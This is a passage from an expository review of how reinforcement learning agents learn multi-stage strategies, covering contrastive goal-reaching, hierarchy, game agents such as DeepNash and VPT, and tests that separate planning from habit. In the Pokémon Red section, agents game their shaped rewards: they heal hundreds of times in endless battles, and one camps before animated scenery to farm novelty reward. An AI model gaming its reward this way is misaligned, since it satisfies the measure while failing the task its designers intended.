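Agents with no built-in hierarchy have since mastered large games such as Dota 2, but with shaped rewards and vast amounts of play. Contrastive reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because it uses no reward function at all. The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the current state and a goal state as input, and it learns in a loop:

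1. The agent tries to reach a goal and stores everything that happened.
2. The algorithm draws a stored state s and action a, together with a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. The delay is random, and with γ = 0.99 it averages about 100 steps. This later state is the positive example, and later states from other draws are the negatives.
3. One network turns (s, a) into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state g into a vector ψ(g). Their dot product is the score f(s, a, g). Training raises the positive example's share of the total, e^f(s, a, g₁) / Σⱼ e^f(s, a, gⱼ), where g₁ is the positive example and the sum includes the negatives.
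4. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal it has been set.

The trained score has a precise meaning:

f(s, a, g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

Q(s, a, g) is the discounted probability of being in g after taking action a in state s, and ρ(g) is how common g is among future states in general. Suppose the door is open in 10% of the treasure hunter's sampled futures overall, in 30% of those that follow picking up the key, and in 5% of those that follow wandering. For the goal "door open", picking up the key scores log(0.30/0.10) = log 3 ≈ 1.1, and wandering scores log(0.05/0.10) = log 0.5 ≈ −0.7. The score is a kind of value function that ranks actions by where they tend to lead, without specifying a route.

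In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave the agent one difficult goal to aim for on every attempt. Earlier versions of the agent had practised on goals of graded difficulty that people had picked. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth task was a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze.

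The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. In all three arm tasks, it learned first to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up and direct it. In the block task, it learned all of this before its first success. The agent did better than both a version that practised on the human-picked range of goals and a standard method with detailed rewards for progress, which rarely reached the goal.

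Some of this order was unavoidable, since a robot can't lift a block before its hand has reached it. The stages are the researchers' descriptions of saved behaviour, so they don't show that the network represents "slide" and "lift" as separate units. Some of the early behaviour, such as punching the lid until it flipped over, didn't help with the task. The agent always aimed at the hard goal when it acted, but the policy updates used many other goals. Nobody supplied these, so they must have come from the agent's own experience. Intermediate states could therefore serve as practice goals. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, it did worse.

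The researchers say they do not know why the method explores so well. Before the first success, the critic has no experience of the goal, so its scores for reaching it should be meaningless. One clue is that the method stopped working when they replaced the two separate vectors with a single network that took state, action and goal together. When they set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed toward it and got stuck, so persistence toward a goal does not guarantee broad exploration.

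### Deeper networks, new behaviour

The networks in most reinforcement learning agents have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly.

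The agents' behaviour also changed with network depth, although they received no reward for walking or climbing. The humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer agent collapsed while trying to get past, while a 256-layer agent vaulted the wall or sat on top of it and wriggled across.

In another maze, the agent had to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze. An agent can take the detour by moving toward higher values, with no subgoal at the corner.

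Wang and colleagues also asked whether depth helped agents find better data or make better use of it. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Agents therefore needed both good exploration, as in Nachum and colleagues' work, and a network able to represent what they had found.

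Depth also helped agents stitch short trips into longer ones. After training on trips of at most 3 units, 4-layer agents could manage only the easiest new trip, of 4 units, while 64-layer agents sometimes completed the hardest, around a 6-unit maze. But standard TD methods did not improve beyond 4 layers, and even contrastive learning gained little from depth on fixed datasets. Whether extra layers do the same job as repeated computation in a recurrent network is a separate question.

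### Where hierarchy still wins

Liu's agent could reach its goal after thousands of attempts, but some tasks give an agent much less to learn from. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built tasks in which an agent had to visit coloured locations in a set order and received a single reward for completing the whole sequence. They began with networks trained to predict expert agents' next actions, in a grid world and with a four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

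Probes could decode the expert's current subgoal from the grid-world network's activations. To test whether these representations could control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small linear controller for each subgoal to change the activations halfway through the network's layers. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the network completed sequences that combined subgoals in new ways and were longer than any in its training data.

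They then removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce controllers and to decide when to replace them:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The code z determines the current controller, z̃ is a proposed new code, and the gate β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the old controller stays, and at β = 1 the new one replaces it. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded sequence, including future steps. The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals, although nothing in the training objective explicitly encouraged rare switches.

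Finally, they froze these parts and used reinforcement learning, without access to the future, to train a new policy that chose a code only when the gate opened. This policy solved most of the new tasks. GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training, failed when applied to the same pretrained network's individual actions, because only about one attempt in a million succeeded by chance.

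Hierarchy evidently helps with credit assignment as well as exploration. In one comparison, a version that had to choose a new code at every step, rather than keep each choice for longer, started with a fairly high success rate, so it was finding rewards, but it failed to improve. Another comparison reproduced an old failure in which the gate usually opened once at the start and never again, so a single controller ran the whole episode. This happened when the base network kept training together with the metacontroller.

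The subgoals emerged without labels, but the researchers had built the tasks from subgoals, and the experts' behaviour already contained them. The base network had learned by imitation, so the result does not show that reward alone would produce the same structure. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was controlled.

Even with good subgoals, an agent can reach one in a state that ruins the next. A car may arrive at a waypoint pointing straight at a wall. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, studied this problem by letting an expert planner supply the waypoints. Their policy saw the current waypoint and one later goal, and learned to reach the first in a way that left the later one attainable. They varied how far ahead the later goal was, with 50 training runs per setting:

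| Task | Measure | 2nd waypoint | 3rd | 4th | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | Steps to 99% success | 63,400 | 86,300 | 120,300 | 124,700 |
| Ball in a maze | Steps to 99% success | 20,700 | 25,600 | 26,900 | 49,700 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Final success | 99% | 90% | 77% | 78% |
| Walking humanoid | Final success | 46% | 18% | 18% | 0% |

The policy that saw both the current waypoint and the next one performed best on every task, and it generally learned from less data than policies that saw only the current waypoint or only the final goal. A policy that sees the final goal can in principle prepare for everything on the way, but it has to learn about many more combinations of goals, and value has to propagate back from much further away. Because the expert planner found the waypoints, the experiment shows only how useful good subgoals can be once an agent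 has them.

Klissarov and colleagues argue that finding skills is worth the effort only if the agent can use them often enough. This favours hierarchy when an agent faces many related tasks. In the four-room grid, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and the agent with options recovered faster than agents that had learned only single actions. But reusing a fixed skill can cause failures in unusual cases. For example, a skill for opening doors saves time on most doors but may fail on one that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

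For agents with an explicit world model, long skills also reduce the build-up of prediction errors, because a model that predicts the result of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time. Model-free agents make no such predictions, so they don't get this benefit.

Hierarchy can also make an agent easier to interpret, since an observer can check which option is running. Feudal networks are harder to interpret because their goals are directions in a learned space. Vezhnevets and colleagues searched for the later game screens that best matched each goal, and in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge these were often useful waypoints. Liu's agent has no component that outputs its next stage, so the researchers had to identify its skills by watching its behavior.

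## What multi-stage strategies have agents learned in games?

A well-known multi-stage strategy comes from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick destroyed. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind reported that DQN, which received only screen images and the score, had learned to knock a channel through one end of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounced above the wall, destroying brick after brick without touching the paddle.

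The strategy has two stages, and the agent earns most of the reward in the second. But it doesn't sacrifice reward in the first stage, because it also scores points for the bricks it clears to make the channel.

The agent could produce this behavior without aiming to make a tunnel, although the usual description, "digging a tunnel", implies that aim. If the channel nearly always opens in the same place, the agent only needs a habit of holding the paddle in certain positions when certain bricks are missing. As with the four agents that fetch the key, an observer can tell this habit from a policy that aims for a tunnel only if the game changes.

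### Is the tunnel an aim?

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, made changes to Breakout that left its physics alone. They trained A3C, a model-free agent that learns a policy and a value function, on the standard game and then tested it on the altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans with them, so it has an explicit world model. One version of A3C also received labels for the objects on the screen, in case the raw image was what held it back. These are the average scores:

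| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not hurt its performance. In another experiment, hitting bricks of some colours added a point and hitting others subtracted one. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks that added points were on one side. A3C showed no preference for that side.

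This is weak evidence about DQN's tunnel. None of the changes involved a tunnel. A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth as many as DQN had in Montezuma's Revenge, and Kansky and colleagues don't report its score on the standard game, so some of its low scores may reflect poor play in general.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested the tunnel strategy more directly, using a different model-free agent, A2C. The paper used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region and measure how much the output changes. In one frame, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that the agent was aiming at it.

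If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways in a version of Breakout whose state they could edit. The area around the tunnel became brighter when they moved it right and dimmer when they moved it left. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. However, the experiment measured what influenced the network, not where the ball went, so the agent may still have been able to use a tunnel in a new place.

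In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. The score doesn't affect the rules, but the game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route will always see the same score at the same point. It can then use the score as a cue for what to do next. When Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, the agent earned less reward, typically because it died earlier. Someone watching it sweep the maze and dodge enemies would probably not have guessed that its route depended on the displayed score.

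Such checks were rare. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three had further experimental support.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Walls, boxes and ramps were placed randomly, which made the agents' strategies less likely to depend on one layout. Each team had one to three agents, which could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

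At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. The agents learned by self-play, which means that they played against copies of themselves. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Six strategies appeared in turn:

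1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders pushed boxes together into a fort and locked them.
3. About 75 million episodes later, seekers dragged ramps to the fort and jumped in.
4. Another 10 million episodes later, hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the fort. This "box surfing" works because agents can push themselves along while standing on a box they are gripping.
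6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort.

This sequence developed over the course of training, and no agent carries it out as a plan. The multi-stage strategy within a single episode is shorter. In its final version, the hiders lock the ramps, lock the spare boxes and close themselves in, and rewards begin when the seekers are released. Discounting was a minor obstacle, because with a discount factor of 0.998, a reward 96 steps away kept about 83% of its weight.

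Discovering that a fort was worth building was much harder, and self-play helped. Agents always faced opponents about as good as themselves, and each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence of strategies to end with the defence against ramps.

It also helped that the agents received the positions of visible objects instead of raw images, and that the value function had information about the whole arena during training. When the value function was limited to what each agent saw, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use. Varied environments helped too. All six strategies appeared even with one agent per team, as long as the walls were random. Only two appeared with one agent per team, no walls and fixed starting positions.

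The trained agents coped fairly well with some new conditions. When Baker and colleagues added more hiders, ramps or boxes than the agents had seen in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. But the fort-building skill did not transfer well. When agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder, those with hide-and-seek experience learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up no better. This suggests that their fort-building did not come from a general understanding of enclosure. The experienced agents did have an advantage on three of the other four tests, including one on placing boxes at marked sites. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

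The strategies were also hard to predict from the rules. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food scattered around the arena. They pushed the immobile seekers into a corner before the chase began and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

### Bluffing in Stratego

An agent starts receiving rewards within about 100 steps in hide-and-seek, but it may have to wait hundreds of moves in the board game Stratego. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the strongest, the 10, if it attacks first. Revealing a piece's rank therefore helps the opponent, even when the piece wins.

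Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called DeepNash by self-play, without human games, search or an explicit model of what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can keep cycling between strategies. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If one player starts to favour heads, the other adapts, the first adapts back, and neither settles on the safe strategy of choosing at random. When both players choose at random, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

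DeepNash's training method repeats three steps to avoid this cycling:

1. It changes the reward so that a player pays a cost for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does. The cost is η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where π(a) is the player's probability for the action, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's and η sets the strength. With η = 0.2, choosing an action 90% of the time when the reference chooses it 50% of the time costs about 0.12. The opponent gains whatever the player pays, so the game stays zero-sum.
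2. The players learn in this modified game until their policies settle.
3. The settled policies become the new reference, and the process starts again.

In simple games, this sequence provably approaches an equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the sequence with a deep network and adds steps that remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and placed third in its rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, none of which it had played in training.

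Perolat and colleagues describe several Stratego matches in which their agent, DeepNash, seemed to trade material for information. In one, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent's best pieces were exposed and its own were still hidden. Its value function rated the position 0.403 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and it won. In another match, DeepNash could have taken a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability, likely because the capture would have revealed the 9.

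It also appeared to bluff. It once chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent sent its Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy.

These examples come from individual matches, and Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience. A simpler explanation is that near an equilibrium, a player has to move strong and weak pieces in similar ways, or the opponent could tell them apart. A policy that mixes its moves like this will sometimes chase an 8 with a Scout, even if nothing in the network represents what the opponent believes. Wins against strong players show that the overall policy is good, but not whether the network represents the opponent's beliefs.

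DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player by a large margin and used far less computation than earlier efforts. Ataraxos combines self-play with search during the game, so its success is weak evidence of how well a policy can play without search.

Better evidence on that comes from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for seven days on four GPUs, using plain policy-gradient self-play and a reward based only on winning or losing. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

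### The diamond pickaxe in Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent to provide a curriculum. The player gathers materials in a large, randomly generated world and turns them into tools, and each tool gives access to new materials. To make a diamond pickaxe, a player has to:

- chop logs and turn them into planks, sticks and a crafting table
- make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine stone
- make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, then mine and smelt iron
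- make an iron pickaxe and use it to mine diamonds

A proficient person usually needs more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second. Even the first log is hard to get by chance, because the agent has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. An agent that presses the button at random half the time will manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) started with about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play with their inputs recorded and trained a network on this smaller dataset to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They labelled the online videos with that network and trained a policy to imitate the players. They then trained the policy further on videos of the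 early game, and finally applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent never uses the labelling network to choose actions, so it still acts without an explicit world model.

The researchers gave each agent 10 minutes per episode and compared the results with those of people who had the same goal:

| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
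| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent trained with reinforcement learning from a random starting network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, although it had the same reward for every item. An agent first trained on the general videos, without the extra early-game training, got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces but never learned to smelt the iron.

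Imitation alone was not enough either. The policy trained on the general videos made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. With reinforcement learning, the policy learned to combine rare fragments of human behaviour into a fairly reliable sequence.

The agent had to preserve skills that were not yet useful. An agent that is still learning to chop logs gets no reward for knowing how to make a pickaxe, so training can erase that knowledge before the agent needs it. Baker and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make a crafting table but did not progress further.

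An agent can learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that an agent called Dreamer 3 learned to do this from scratch in 1,400 hours of play, and that its successor, Dreamer 4, learned instead from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without entering the game during training. But both agents learn an explicit world model, so they don't show that a model-free agent could do the same.

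### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996, involves even longer delays between a decision and its consequences. The player explores a world of towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and fights gym leaders for badges. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agents saw the screen, a map of the places they had visited, their team's health and levels, and a list of completed events. The reward had four parts:

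- 2 points for each completed event, such as winning a battle against a trainer
- 0.005 points for each new location
- a bonus for restoring the team's health
- a bonus for the team's levels

The standard agent began with Squirtle, which has an advantage against the first gym leader, Brock. The agent beat Brock in 99% of episodes and reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is, in 85%. It beat the second gym leader in only 27% and never completed the last of the seven tracked milestones. Skilled human players completed all seven every time.

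The agent's behavior depended heavily on the details of the reward. Without the bonus for new locations, it reached no milestones. With that bonus ten times larger, it explored constantly, avoided battles to save steps, and beat Brock in only 4% of episodes.

The health bonus caused a different problem because it rewarded healing without penalizing damage, so it lacked the cancelling property that makes shaped rewards safe. Agents that started with another creature, Bulbasaur, learned to fight wild bats in nearly endless battles in which each side drained the other's health. These agents healed about 400 times per episode and never reached Cerulean City.

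In one experiment, the agent chose its own first creature. It consistently picked Charmander, which is a poor choice against Brock but takes one less step to reach than Squirtle. The discount factor explains this choice, because at γ = 0.997, getting the 2-point event reward one step later reduces its value by 0.006 points. Beating Brock also earns 2 points, but more than 3,000 steps later, when discounting has reduced them to about 0.0002. The extra step therefore loses about 25 times the discounted reward for beating Brock. An agent with a perfect model of the game could still prefer Charmander under this reward, so the choice is not evidence of poor look-ahead.

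No version of the agent reached the third gym, which is behind a small tree. To get past the tree, the player has to find an item that teaches the move Cut, have a creature that can learn it, teach the move through a menu and use it in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. The researchers could have added rewards for these steps, but they warn that each new reward may introduce new exploits.

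Peter Whidden, one of the paper's authors, had built an earlier agent that had trouble even leaving the first town. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that he rewarded it for seeing unfamiliar screens, and it stayed in front of an animated patch of scenery that kept producing them. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

Training was still fragile in 2026. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that PPO agents can clear two gyms with heavy reward shaping but often repeat actions or open menus over and over. Their system adds several mechanisms to counter these loops, and its tasks end with the first rival battle, well before Brock, the first gym leader.

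### How the cases compare

In Minecraft and Pokémon Red, researchers rewarded most stages separately, so the agents rarely had to learn a stage only for what it made possible later. In hide-and-seek and Stratego, individual stages earned no reward, but the agents played opponents close to their own level.

| Game | Stages within one game | Guidance besides the main reward | Tests under altered conditions |
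|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2: open a channel, then send the ball through it | None; every brick scores | Yes, but on other agents: small changes to the game lowered scores, and saliency did not follow a moved tunnel |
| Hide-and-seek | About 3: lock ramps, lock boxes, build a fort | Self-play, random arenas, a value function that saw everything | Yes: coped with extra hiders, ramps and boxes; mixed results on new tasks |
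| Stratego (DeepNash) | No fixed number; bluffs last several moves | Self-play, removal of unlikely moves and obvious mistakes | New opponents, same rules |
| Minecraft (VPT) | About 12 items | Human videos, a reward for each item, a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | New random worlds, same rules |
| Pokémon Red | 7 milestones, of which the standard agent reached about 4 | Rewards for events, exploration, healing and levels | No: Pleines and colleagues started agents from a fixed state and did not address generalisation |

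## What behaviour separates planning from habit?

Animals cannot explain their choices, so psychologists distinguish planning from habit by changing something in the world and checking whether the animal's behaviour changes with it. The altered versions of Breakout use the same idea.

The standard test is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that deliver food pellets of different flavours. Once an animal has learned to press both, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. The animal then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver food, so it cannot learn from new outcomes. An animal that plans should now prefer the lever for the other flavour, while one that presses out of habit should show no preference, because both levers delivered food in the past. The test needs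 two levers because an animal that has recently felt ill may press less in general.

Animals tend to pass this test early in training but may fail it after long practice, so a lever press that starts as a planned action can become a habit.

The treasure hunter trained by TD fails the test too, because it keeps fetching the key after someone removes the treasure. But the test is fair only if the agent can find out that the outcome has lost its value. Experimenters can tell human participants this. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a "slips of action" task in which people see the worthless outcomes crossed out and then have to stop responding to the cues that lead to them. The Sokoban agents in this section see only the board, so if someone penalized them for solving levels after training had ended, they would keep solving levels whether or not they planned.

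### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats a similar test many times. On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to room *a* 70% of the time and room *b* 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Each room offers two more options, which pay money with different probabilities. These probabilities drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

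The most informative trials are those where the first choice leads to the unusual room and the person then wins. Suppose the person values everything at 0.5, and each win moves an estimate halfway toward 1 while each loss moves it halfway toward 0. The person chooses A, lands in room *b* and wins.

A person acting from habit who chooses A and then wins credits A for the win. The value of A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so the person chooses A again.

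A planner credits the option that paid, so room *b* is now worth 0.75 and room *a* is still worth 0.5. The planner then works out where each first choice is likely to lead:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, despite having just won with A. Over many trials, the two strategies leave different patterns:

| What happened on the last trial | Habit | Planner |
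|---|---|---|
| Usual room, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Unusual room, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Usual room, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual room, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found a mixture of habit and planning. Fourteen were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as expected from habit. For ten, the effect of a win depended on which room they had reached, as expected from planning. Seven showed both effects. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

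### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues showed with simulations that an agent can produce the planner's pattern of choices without working out where A and B lead. The task had become popular because it seemed to identify planning from choices alone.

In the original task, a simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simulated habit learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brings no advantage. An agent trained on reward would therefore have no incentive to plan in this task.

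Akam and colleagues simplified the task so that planning earned more reward. The usual room now came up 80% of the time, and each room had only one option. One room gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities switched between the rooms from time to time. The planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%.

The habit learner's choices now showed part of the planner's pattern, even though its update ignored which room it had reached. The cause was its preferences before each trial. When the habit learner strongly prefers an option, that option is usually the right one, meaning the one that tends to lead to the better room. A right choice leads to a win in the unusual room only 4% of the time, compared with 16% for a wrong choice. Wins in the unusual room therefore tend to follow choices the agent was already unsure about, and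 an unsure agent switches more easily. Akam and colleagues could remove this false signal by including the tendency to repeat right choices in the statistical analysis.

No such correction removes the signal from an agent that treats the last result as a cue. This agent follows four fixed rules:

- after a win in room *a*, choose A
- after a win in room *b*, choose B
- after a loss in room *a*, choose B
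- after a loss in room *b*, choose A

A model-free agent can behave like a planner by following rules based only on the last trial. If it chooses A, lands in room *b* and wins, for example, it switches to B, as a planner would. Ordinary model-free learning can produce these rules, since the agent only has to learn separate values for A and B after each kind of result. With well-chosen settings, the agent also wins more often than the simple habit learner, so training on reward would favour it. An experimenter can still tell it from a planner by looking at earlier trials, which affect a planner's estimates but not this agent's choices.

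A slightly richer agent passes that check as well. It assumes that one room is currently the good one and updates its belief after every trial. If it starts undecided and wins in room *b*, the probability that *b* is the good room rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. It follows a fixed rule of choosing B whenever *b* is probably the good room. This agent won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models of both to the data.

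Recurrent networks can learn to behave like planners from reward alone. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used A2C, a model-free algorithm, to train one on a version of the two-step task in which planning earned more reward. The network's choices showed the pattern expected of a planner. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) explain such results as learning at two speeds. Model-free training slowly adjusts the network's weights, and the trained weights then implement a second, faster learning algorithm in the network's activations. This second algorithm lets the network respond to a new win or loss without changing its weights.

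A model-free training algorithm can thus produce an agent that learns differently from the algorithm itself, but it is much less clear that the agent plans. The network received its rewards as input, and its performance fell to chance without them. It could remember where its last win came from, which is all that the four fixed rules require. *Learning to reinforcement learn* includes a caveat about the model-based interpretation. The same doubt applies to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which gave the language model GPT-3 the two-step task in written prompts and concluded from its answers that it used a deliberate, model-based approach.

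*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a stronger version, in which the experimenters sometimes reverse where the first choices lead. If A now usually leads to room *b*, a win in room *b* is a reason to choose A, but an agent following the fixed rules would still choose B. An agent could cope by using recent transitions as further cues, but it would then be tracking where its actions lead, which is part of what a model does. The paper also cites a finding that a distracting second task normally disrupts people's planning, but after extensive practice on the two-step task, it no longer disrupts their apparently planned choices. They may have replaced planning with an automatic strategy that resembles it.

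### Storing places instead of rewards

Some agents can adapt to a changed reward without simulating anything because they store predictions about places separately from rewards. The successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

Here 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward available there and adds up the results:

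V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′), summed over all s′

With γ = 0.9, the treasure hunter's entries from the start are 1 for the start, 0.9 for holding the key, 0.81 for being at the door and 0.729 for having the door open. Only the last state has a reward, so the start is worth 0.729, the same value that TD learning gives. If the agent finds out that the treasure is gone, it sets that reward to 0, and the value of the start immediately becomes 0.

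If someone changes the lock but leaves the treasure in place, the agent's entry for getting from the start to an open door remains 0.729, so it still fetches the old key, which is now useless. The entry changes only after the agent experiences the new lock, and the correction then has to spread back through the earlier states. According to *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, an agent can learn the entries by TD, without a model of single steps. In effect, it treats each visit to a state as a reward of 1.

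Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, illustrate the difference with simulations of the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In one, the agent explores a maze freely and then learns that one place contains a reward. In the other, it learns the shortest route to a reward and then finds that a barrier blocks the way. These are the agents that can choose correctly at once, without practising the whole route again:

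| What the agent stores | Reward changes | Route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Values, learned by TD | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Model of single steps, used to plan | Yes | Yes |

Russek and colleagues also tested two extensions that recompute the stored predictions. One does this when the agent chooses, and the other does it between choices by replaying old experience. Both handle more kinds of change, but they add back some of the computation that the successor representation was meant to save.

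*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests the same distinction in people. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening images. Both swaps reverse which opening image leads to the larger reward, but an agent with a successor representation would change its choice only if the rewards were swapped.

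The contrastive agents that learned to reach a single hard goal also store predictions of this kind, since they learn how likely each future state is after an action. Their ability to pursue a new goal is therefore weak evidence of planning. Adapting to a changed route is better evidence, and Sokoban requires this on every new level because the walls and boxes are in different places. Stored predictions about one level are no use on the next, where the network would have to compute new ones from the picture.

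### A network that can compute before it moves

The network behind most of the Sokoban evidence is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A few ordinary layers turn the picture of the board into a grid of features, with one cell for each square.
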